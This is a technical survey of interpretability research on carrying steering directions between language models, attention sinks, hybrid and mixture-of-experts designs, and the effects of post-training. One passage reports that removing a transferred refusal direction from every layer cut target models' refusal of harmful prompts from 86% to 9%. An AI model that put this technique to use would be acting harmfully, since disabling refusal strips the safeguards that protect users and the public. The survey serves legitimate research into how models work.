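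Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. The length of the vectors may also matter. When Syed tested Llama's own direction, random vectors of the same length changed at most two replies. Random vectors matched in length to the carried directions changed many more, so the carried directions were probably longer. A large enough push in almost any direction might stop a model from adding code to its replies. Refusal is a better test because a model is much less likely to refuse a harmless request by accident.

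### Eleven models and 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal, sentiment and correctness directions between the 11 chat models whose refusal directions they had measured. The models have 1 to 72 billion parameters and form 110 ordered pairs. The correctness direction was used to answer multiple-choice questions. To compute it, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the right one for each of 50 labeled questions, then averaged the differences. The model's answer to a new question is the option whose activation projects furthest along this direction. They compared this method with zero-shot scoring, which picks the option whose words the model assigns the highest probability. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

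A model could serve as a target only if its own direction had a clear effect. This leaves 100 pairs for refusal, because Mistral-7B rarely refuses, and 90 for ARC. The other two tests use all 110. The table shows how the results depend on the text used to fit the map. The refusal column gives the results of adding the direction on harmless prompts.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
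|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabeled prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random direction through the ordinary map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

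The relevant prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, the answer options of 200 questions from each test for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. Negative recovery means the transferred direction chose answers worse than zero-shot scoring did. The 16% figure for ARC is compatible with no benefit, because its 95% interval runs from −23% to 46%.

For the refusal direction, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to bring average recovery to 102%, though the weakest of 500 runs reached only 44%. For the correctness direction, recovery rose more gradually as text was added. On ARC, it was 43% with the answer options of 10 questions from each test and 88% with the options of 200 questions from each test.

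In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was steered with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B and asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. It answered normally when the map between the two models was built from ordinary questions alone. When the map was built from harmful and harmless instructions as well, the model responded that it could not help, as it did when steered with its own direction.

Model family and size made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred once the map's training data included relevant prompts. Average recovery was 102% both within and across families. Recovery was 101% when a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama was used in the 70-billion-parameter one, and 96% in the opposite direction. The two smallest targets had recoveries of 97% and 102%, which is evidence against Agarwal's size threshold as a general rule. On ARC, however, directions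 from the two smallest models transferred poorly to some targets, with recovery as low as −25%.

Pinto's concern about strength applies here too, since these refusal figures use one strength for each target. For one of their five sets of prompts, Armstrong and colleagues also compared effects over the full range of strengths. Recovery was then 67% with the ordinary map and 95% with the map that used the relevant prompts, a smaller difference than at a single strength but still a large one.

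Removing refusal was harder than inducing it. When the researchers removed a single carried direction from every layer, adding relevant prompts to the map raised recovery only from 71% to 82%. A direction that fits one layer may fit the others poorly, so they repeated the experiment with a separate map and direction for each layer. Recovery then averaged 101%, and the target models refused 9% of harmful prompts, down from 86% before the intervention, though Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 40%.

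### Why the text matters

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to the coverage of the texts used to fit the maps. A map can translate a direction accurately only if those texts vary along it. If they don't, the regression can't determine what the direction corresponds to in the other model, and the penalty pushes its translation towards zero.

They measure this with a coverage score. For a direction δ in model A, it is

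c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

XᵀX records how much A's activations vary across the texts. The calculation is easier to follow in two dimensions. Suppose that the activations have a variation of 100 along a horizontal axis and 1 along a vertical axis, and the penalty λ is 10. Ridge regression keeps a share of each component equal to

variation / (variation + λ)

This is 100/110, or 0.91, for the horizontal component and 1/11, or 0.09, for the vertical one. A horizontal direction therefore has a coverage of 0.91 and a vertical direction 0.09. A diagonal direction of length 1 has equal components along both axes, so its coverage is

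c = √((0.91² + 0.09²) / 2) ≈ 0.65

If the two models correspond perfectly, the right translation is also diagonal, at 45°. But the map has kept most of the horizontal component and lost most of the vertical one, so the carried direction is only about 6° from horizontal, an error of 39°. If the researcher adds texts that raise the vertical variation to 50, coverage rises to 0.87 and the error falls to about 2.5°.

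Armstrong and colleagues prove a general limit on this error. If the models correspond linearly on the relevant texts, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The number κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the example, κ is 1 and the limit is about 50°.

Low coverage doesn't always mean a large error, because shrinking every component equally leaves the direction unchanged. If both axes had a variation of 1, the diagonal direction would have a coverage of only 0.09 but would still translate correctly without noise. The score is therefore better for confirming that a map has enough data than for predicting how large its error will be.

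The experiments broadly support this account. The refusal direction had a coverage of 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the relevant prompts. Across all the maps, refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, while those below 0.8 averaged 4%. But among maps trained on the same text, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do better at refusal, so it mostly distinguishes good training text from bad. A simpler check, how accurately the map predicts the target model's activations on the prompts that define the direction, predicted recovery about equally well.

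The ARC result shows that fitting the map on text about the same subject isn't enough. Recovery on ARC was only 16%, even though the ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

Coverage also helps explain earlier failures. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) had reported in *Thinking in Different Spaces* that maps fitted on one domain failed on others. In the new study, maps fitted on a single domain explained 48% of the variance in that domain, but predicted activations in other domains much worse than guessing each domain's average activation. A map fitted on all nine domains explained 47%. A map fitted on eight domains still did worse than guessing the average on the ninth, so fitting a map on fairly varied text doesn't guarantee that it will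 work on a new domain.

The poor results for Bulgarian and Czech might have a similar cause if the map's training text contained little of either language. Limited coverage could also be part of Syed's problem, because Syed used only 115 prompts. After the average is subtracted, their activations span at most 114 dimensions of a space that has many more.

### What a recovery of 102% shows

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the transfer of refusal shows a correspondence between the models' mechanisms, but I think the result supports a narrower conclusion. If harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters in each model, a map fitted on those prompts can predict well only by sending each of A's clusters to the matching cluster in B. It then also sends the line between A's clusters to the line between B's, which is B's own refusal direction. The map needs no labels to do this because it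 is fitted on the same prompts in both models.

This would work for any model A that separates the two kinds of prompt, even if A doesn't use the distinction to refuse. Mistral-7B served as a source even though its direction had little effect on its own behavior. When the map included all the relevant prompts, every run of every pair recovered at least 67%, including the pairs with Mistral as the source. A direction that rarely makes Mistral refuse can therefore make other models refuse. The models share a way of distinguishing the prompts, and the target model's own processing turns that distinction into a refusal.

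The lower figure of 54% may be better evidence of shared structure, because the researchers fitted that map without the harmful instructions. Results for individual target models ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

Other work suggests that the method for building the map also matters. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) transferred refusal steering between Llama and Qwen models and measured how often the target models then complied with harmful requests. For one pair, the compliance rate ranged from 0.3% to 83.6% depending on the mapping method. Even with the best method for each pair, the rate was below 30% for some pairs and above 80% for others. These results make me doubt that model family and size generally matter as little as they did in the 110-pair study.

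Transferring a refusal direction from another model also saves little work. Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction in the target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it recovered 97%. Anyone who can run the target model on those prompts therefore doesn't need a map between the models.

There is a stronger case for transferring a correctness direction, because unlabeled answers don't show which ones are right. On ARC, the transferred direction had a recovery of 88%, compared with −14% for the main axis of variation among the answers. The labels from the source model therefore supplied information that the target's activations alone did not. But the transfer saved only a little labeling, since about 25 labeled questions in the target would have produced an equally good direction.

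The study is a preprint on models from 2024. Its method requires access to the target model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for closed models.

### Directions that are expensive to find

Reusing a direction from another model should be more useful when the direction takes a lot of work to find. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides an example in newer models. Reasoning models often check their work repeatedly without changing the answer, and Vitenko looked for a direction that would reduce this checking in Qwen3-1.7B. The method required training two additional models, one to describe activations in words and the other to turn descriptions back into activations. Vitenko edited the descriptions at 35 points in a single solution, replacing predictions of doubt with predictions that the solution would continue. The direction was the average change in the rebuilt activations.

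Vitenko then used ridge regression to transfer the direction to three larger Qwen3 models and added it at paragraph breaks in their reasoning. The table shows how much this reduced the number of tokens on 400 mathematics questions. Negative values mean longer answers.

| Model | Carried direction | Difference of averages computed in the target | Carried random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | 26.7% | −6.6% |
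| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | 25.9% | −7.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | Not tested | −3.5% (on development questions) |

The direction reduced tokens by 30.2% in the original model, so it worked about as well in a model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Accuracy on these questions fell by less than one percentage point in the larger models. On harder competition problems it fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points, perhaps because some of the checking was useful.

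Vitenko did not train the additional models for each target, so the study doesn't measure how much of a native direction's effect the carried direction recovers. The carried direction did outperform a simpler direction computed in two of the targets. But all four models share a developer and a tokenizer, and Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each target. The results show that carrying a direction can work in 2025 models, but the study doesn't test whether it works between model families.

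### Reading a concept and changing it

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether carrying a direction from one model to another works as well for probes, which detect a concept, as it does for steering. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, two of which are newer than any model in the 110-pair study.

Within each model, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that steered best. The difference between two groups' averages points from one group to the other, but a good probe also gives less weight to directions along which examples in the same group vary a lot. If positive reviews differ greatly in length, for instance, it will give less weight to directions that reflect length. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same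 amount. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% as much steering effect as the difference of averages.

The two kinds of direction also need different translations. A steering direction is a change in A's activations, so the map from A to B translates it directly. A probe w turns an activation into a score, and to use it in B, the researcher first has to express B's activations in A's coordinates. If M is the map from B to A, the score is

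w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B

apart from a constant. The carried probe is therefore Mᵀw, which uses the map in the opposite direction. Armstrong and colleagues could use the forward map for sentiment because their probe was a difference of averages.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of models, giving 12 comparisons. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's advantage over chance, and transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the native steering effect. Steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

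This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is tentative. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance. The probes were also close to the maximum AUROC, which makes losses look small. After correcting for this, the probes kept 65–79% of their performance, and probing did better than steering in nine comparisons.

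Some of the steering loss could arise because the maps fit the relevant texts poorly. They explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the maps may be partly responsible. Adding unlabeled texts of the relevant kind to the data used to fit the maps, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would show whether the gap between probing and steering persists when the maps also fit those texts well.

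### Beyond pairs and single directions

Fitting a map for every pair of models also becomes a lot of work as the number of models grows. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, instead project each model's activations into a shared space defined by a set of anchors, so a new model only has to be connected to that space.

Directions are also among the simplest findings to transfer between models. Armstrong and colleagues did not try SAE features or circuits, which they note may need different kinds of maps. The crosscoder that moved a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen is one way to translate individual features, although training it with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Circuits are harder to transfer because a single vector doesn't describe an attention head. A researcher would have to translate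 both what the head attends to and what it copies, then find components in the new model that supply its input and use its output.

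## Which changes in architecture and training undo older findings?

Most of the models compared so far use full attention in every layer and use every parameter to process every token. Many models released in 2025 and 2026 depart from this design, and developers also train many of them to reason at length in writing. An older finding can fail in such a model because the structure it describes is missing or works differently.

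### Attention sinks and very large activations

In many older transformers, attention heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. These models usually also have massive activations, which are a few values in the residual stream that are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, often at the first token.

Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, encourages sinks. The head computes a query from the current token and a key from each position it can read, and the score s_j measures how well the key at position j matches the query. The weight on position j is

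α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. An induction head, for example, has nothing useful to copy when the current token hasn't appeared before. It does the least harm if its weight goes to a position whose contribution is small or always the same. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. If a head can attend to 100 positions and the first scores 8 points higher than each of the others, the first gets 97% of the weight.

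In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how the first token comes to have huge values in the residual stream of Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. The result points in a direction to which an early MLP block responds very strongly. That block writes the huge values into the residual stream, where they stay until a late block cancels them. In all seven models tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these values when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that the values emerge abruptly within one layer.

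The huge values then help create the sink. Before each attention block, the model rescales every position's vector to a standard length. Where a few huge values dominate the original length, the rescaled vector is nearly the same for any token. Its key is therefore nearly constant, and heads can learn queries that match it.

Sinks and huge values occur together in the usual design, but sinks don't depend on the huge values. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. When they added a second rescaling after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks were only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they replaced the rescaling with a function that treats each value separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and the sink measure rose to 61.0%. All of these models predicted text about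 equally well, so good predictions don't depend on the huge values either.

GPT-2 forms its sink differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, attribute it to a learned query bias, the first MLP block's treatment of position information, and structure in the weights that produce the keys. Architectures that lack any one of these still have sinks, so the attention pattern recurs much more widely than any single circuit that explains it.

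### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If sinks form because heads have no way to do nothing, a design that provides one should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study from the Qwen team, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the current token's vector, W holds learned weights, σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of how it divides its attention. The table compares 15-billion-parameter models with different gates, trained on 400 billion tokens.

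| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the output, but identical for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |
| On the values that heads copy | 29.7% | 125 |

The attention sink almost disappeared only when the gate could differ between heads, respond to the current token and get close to zero. A gate on the copied values responds instead to the token the head copies from, so it can't switch the head off just for the current token. This gate removed most of the large activations but left a substantial sink, which again shows that large activations and sinks don't always occur together.

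The model with the best gate also predicted text slightly better than the model without one. Sinks are the clearest case of a widespread structure that depended on a design choice. In most of the models that had them, the attention heads had no better alternative. Because sinks appeared in so many models, researchers could reasonably have mistaken them for a general property of language models.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a learned sink term instead. Each head has a learned number b that competes with the real tokens for attention:

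α_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

In GPT-OSS, the attention weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, but Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found that its full-attention layers still attend to the first token. There was reason to expect otherwise, because the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments in which learned key biases absorbed the attention that had gone to the first token.

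*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is because some heads use the sink at the first token to add a fixed vector to their output, as a constant offset. The learned term can't supply that offset, because it has no content and attention to it adds nothing to the output. If the hypothesis is right, gated models must do without the offset or produce it another way.

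Sinks can also appear at some layers of a newer model and not at others. Yang and Song counted a layer as having a sink on a given prompt when at least half of its heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. Only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B have full attention. Of 50 prompts of 256 tokens, 11 met the criterion at layer 15 and 11 at layer 47, but none did at the next full-attention layer after either. Qwen3.6 differs from older models in several ways at once, so we can't tell from these figures which change is responsible.

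Gates also affect how researchers should look for other kinds of head. In a gated model, a head could have a perfect prefix-matching score for induction and contribute almost nothing because its gate is closed. This is a real possibility, since the average gate value in the best model of Qiu and colleagues was only 0.116. Researchers looking for induction heads in a gated model should therefore measure each head's output after the gate.

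### Retrieval in hybrid models

Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the context length. Hybrid models need less compute because they keep full attention in only part of the network. Elsewhere they use sliding-window attention, which covers only a recent stretch of text, such as the last 128 tokens, or linear attention (in the broad sense that includes Mamba), which compresses all the earlier text into a state of fixed size.

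*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3 among the models that combine full or sparse attention with linear attention, and Gemma 4 among those that combine full attention with sliding windows. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found growing use of designs that use different mechanisms in different layers. They also report that high-performing models still keep some way to look up individual past tokens.

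*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding that a small set of retrieval heads in ordinary transformers copies information from long contexts. In hybrids, which replace some full-attention layers with windowed or linear ones, these heads should be in the remaining full-attention layers, because a windowed head can't attend directly to distant tokens and a linear layer doesn't store past tokens separately. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) supports this. In hybrids of attention and Mamba-like layers, 15% of the attention heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval, while removing all attention destroyed it. The paper concluded that the other layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

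That conclusion goes too far, because removing attention can show that attention is necessary but not that the other layers are unnecessary. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, intervened on the linear layers instead. They gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B short after successive layers, retrieval stayed at chance until they kept layer 19. That layer has full attention, so the lookup happens where the older findings would suggest.

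The three linear layers just before layer 19 build the query that layer 19 uses, through full attention, to find the matching dictionary entry. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied those layers' output at the final token from the first run into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. When they computed layer 19's query without the linear layers, it picked the right entry on only about half of the prompts, but when they computed only the keys without them, it always picked the right one.

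Removing the linear layers is less informative than copying their output. Without the first linear layer, accuracy fell to 5% or less in every model. But removing the first three in Qwen3.5-9B also ruined its ability to predict ordinary text, so those layers may do basic processing on all text, as the first-layer head in the *Architecture, Not Scale* study might. Removing the three layers before layer 19 left accuracy at 100%, because later full-attention layers could still find the answer, so a researcher who measured only accuracy after removal would have missed those three layers.

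### Moving a working part between hybrids

The same study moved a working part of a circuit, as well as a direction, from one model family to another. Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 use different kinds of linear attention. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-building layers in one model with those of the other, using linear maps to translate the activations entering and leaving them. They changed no weights in either model.

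| Layers taken from | Placed in | Accuracy with the layers removed | With a linear projection instead | With the other model's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 24% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 14% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B, cut off after layer 19 | 35% | 30% | 46% |

The last transfer worked poorly compared with the 75% that the shortened Qwen model scored with its own layers. Granite 4.0 7B uses two groups of linear layers, each followed by its own full-attention layer, and the researchers had to run the groups without the attention layer that normally separates them. A computation seems easier to transfer when both models divide it up in the same way.

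The task was also short and artificial, with every answer a single token from a list of eight. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) found more variation with a wider set of retrieval tasks. Nearly half of the predictions of Granite 4.0 1B and RecurrentGemma 2B fitted none of the study's three retrieval mechanisms, while Qwen3.5 4B fell within the range of ordinary transformers. Granite 4.0 1B is one of the models whose layers Zeng and colleagues successfully exchanged with Qwen's, so two models can share a mechanism on one retrieval task and differ on others.

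The older finding about retrieval over long contexts has been a useful guide to design. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to identify the heads that a trained transformer relies on for retrieval, and found that only a few heads in each layer contributed much. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, they kept full attention for those heads and converted the rest to linear attention. With seven linear heads for each full-attention head, the model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for each full-attention layer. In most hybrids, retrieval heads are concentrated in certain layers because the design confines them to the layers with full attention. Mixing both kinds of head within a layer removes that restriction.

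Induction should change similarly. The previous-token head can work in a windowed layer, but an induction head in a layer with a 128-token window can copy directly only from the last 128 tokens. Researchers who test a hybrid with short repeated sequences could therefore find induction heads in its windowed layers that don't help with distant repetitions in a long document. Varying the distance between repetitions would reveal this limit.

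### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The output of the layer is

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The main models of Qiu and colleagues have 128 experts and use eight for each token, so they apply only 2.5 billion of their 15 billion parameters at a time.

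Mixture-of-experts layers are most likely to undo findings about individual neurons. A neuron in an expert can respond only to the tokens that the router sends there. If the router uses 128 experts evenly and picks eight per token, each expert sees one token in 16. Gurnee and colleagues correlated neurons across models trained from different seeds. A similar comparison of mixture-of-experts models would need about 16 times as much text to observe each neuron as often. Two neurons that detect the same property would also correlate poorly if their models' routers divided the relevant tokens differently. The property might also have a separate neuron in each of several experts.

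Circuit analysis also becomes harder because ablating a head changes the residual stream, which can lead the router to choose different experts in later layers. The measured effect then combines the loss of the head's information with the switch in experts. Automated searches that estimate importance from gradients are likely to miss the switch, because gradients describe small changes and a switch is abrupt. One remedy is to run each ablation twice, once with the original experts held fixed and once with the router free to choose again.

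Findings about the residual stream seem to survive better. Qiu and colleagues found that gates removed the attention sink in both mixture-of-experts models and dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The direction that Vitenko transferred from Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, worked about as well in two larger Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models. Experts read from and write to the residual stream as an ordinary MLP block does, so a direction there can have the same effect even if different parameters produce it.

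There is less evidence about whole circuits. Zeng and colleagues compared the dense Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. In both models, several groups of linear layers built queries for different full-attention layers. Removing all of these groups left accuracy at 100% in the dense model but reduced it to 34% in the mixture-of-experts model. This could mean that mixture-of-experts models have fewer backup mechanisms. However, accuracy after removal also depended on size among the smaller dense models. It was 6% with 0.8 billion parameters, 41% with 2 billion and 94% with 4 billion. The mixture-of-experts model may therefore behave like a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. It also has 40 layers, compared with 64 in the dense 27B model, and Zeng and colleagues leave a systematic comparison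 to future work.

### What post-training adds

Post-training turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct final answer, has become an important part of it. If post-training mostly reuses what the base model learned, findings from base models should remain useful afterwards.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues compared Llama-7B with fine-tuned versions of it on a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Largely the same circuit performed the task in every version. The fine-tuned models did better mainly because they were better at handling information about the correct object's position.

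The evidence from reasoning models is more mixed. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on that base. This made the reasoning model backtrack more, but adding the same direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The base model already had the representation, but reasoning training seems to have connected it to backtracking.

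Safety training may likewise link refusal to a distinction that base models already make. In both cases, ablating or steering the direction in the base model would give the wrong idea of what it does later, but a researcher could still use the base model to find the direction.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for reuse. The researchers steered base models at selected points in their reasoning and closed up to 91% of the performance gap to reasoning models while intervening on only 12% of tokens. On this view, the extra training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The 91% is the best result, not a typical one, and successful steering doesn't prove that the reasoning model uses the same internal mechanism.

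Other studies have found features that seem to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified features specific to the chat model, including several related to refusal and one for false information. It also showed that a common way of training crosscoders mislabels many shared features as new. Claims that post-training created a feature therefore need a direct check that the base model lacks it.

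None of this shows how reinforcement learning changes a model's mechanisms. The reasoning model that Ward and colleagues studied was trained to imitate text from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of its own. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces at least occasionally, which is a reason to expect it to begin by strengthening existing mechanisms. A long training run could still build new ones on top of them. Researchers could use checkpoints from such a run to track when a circuit changes, as they did for induction heads in Pythia.

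### When the computation includes the model's own text

A circuit map usually describes a single forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into the next token. A reasoning model may make thousands of these passes before it answers, and each token it writes becomes input to every later pass. The map can still be correct for each pass, but it no longer explains the answer by itself.

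When a model reasons in many steps, a component's importance in one forward pass is a poor guide to its importance for the final answer. Small effects can accumulate. Suppose that a solution has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and that ablating a head lowers the accuracy of each step from 99.9% to 99%. The head would look unimportant in a test on single steps, but ablating it would lower the chance of a correct solution from about 90% to 37%. Backtracking can have the opposite effect, because a model that checks its work may notice and correct the errors.

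Models usually sample tokens at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities, so the same intervention can lead to different solutions on different runs. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by working at the level of sentences. They generated 100 continuations with a given sentence in place and compared the final answers with those from continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning replaced it. The most influential sentences tended to be those that made a plan or backtracked. They also found attention heads that attend heavily from later sentences to a few earlier ones.

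This method only identifies which sentences matter, and a circuit map only shows how the model produced them. Researchers could combine the two by first finding an influential sentence and then tracing the circuit behind its opening tokens. Even then, the written reasoning may leave out something that affects the answer, because later forward passes can also use activations stored at earlier positions.

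### Architecture, data or task?

Sinks depend mainly on the architecture, but training affects how strong they become. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, changing only the learning rate moved the sink measure between 18.6% and 51.5%, and training on twice as much text raised it from 46.0% to 63.3%. Architecture and training also interact in hybrid models. When Liu and colleagues trained small hybrids on contexts of 4,000 tokens, those with sliding windows handled longer texts better than those with linear attention, but the order reversed after further training on contexts of 32,000 tokens.

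Training data has more influence than architecture on which features a model learns and whether some circuits form at all. Induction heads need text in which pairs of tokens recur, and a feature for agreeing with a political party presumably needs either text that expresses that view or post-training that rewards it. A new architecture trained on similar data should therefore have many familiar features, though perhaps in different places. Mamba and Pythia, for example, share many features despite their different architectures.

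The task limits which algorithms a model can use. To answer a question about one entry in a list, a model has to represent which entry the question is about, find it and copy its value. GPT-2 medium did this with attention heads in every layer, while Qwen3.5 divides the work between linear and full attention. For a new design, it helps to ask whether the old mechanism did something the task requires or worked around a limitation of the old design. The attention sink was largely a workaround, so there is good reason to expect it to shrink or disappear in a model with a gate. Any model that answers questions about its prompt needs retrieval, so if the familiar heads are missing, researchers should look for other components that do the same job.

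## How much of the work must be repeated for a new model?

Even if an older finding holds in a new model, researchers have to show that it does. This means choosing a method and a hypothesis, building tools such as dictionaries or maps, working out what the components or features represent, and testing their explanation by intervening on the model. They can easily reuse methods and hypotheses, but they usually have to repeat the other steps, which several groups have looked for ways to shorten.

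### Anthropic's studies from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published a series of studies of increasingly capable models. The first, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and examined a dictionary of about 4,000 features in detail.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They again used SAEs, interpreted features from the text that activated them most, and strengthened features to see how the output changed. But they couldn't reuse the first dictionary, because its directions were specific to the earlier model. They trained three new ones, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from one middle layer. They then had to interpret the new features and repeat the causal tests. For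 example, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) aimed to trace how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another across layers. An SAE on one layer can't show this, so they trained a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It reads the residual stream at each layer and predicts what the MLP blocks at that layer and later ones will add. They also had to build a separate graph of influences for each prompt, and found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

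Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did without a trained dictionary. They looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, on average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

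Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, and nobody has to interpret that direction because the token is its label.

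In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The study reused a good deal of earlier work:

- It adapted an existing test of introspection, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects it.
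- It computed some concept vectors with a published method, which averages activations on prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracts a baseline.
- It returned to the earlier finding that Claude plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Swapping the planned word "fight" for "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

In each case the older work supplied a procedure or a hypothesis, and the evidence came from new experiments. The researchers also had to repeat their main tests in each model. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

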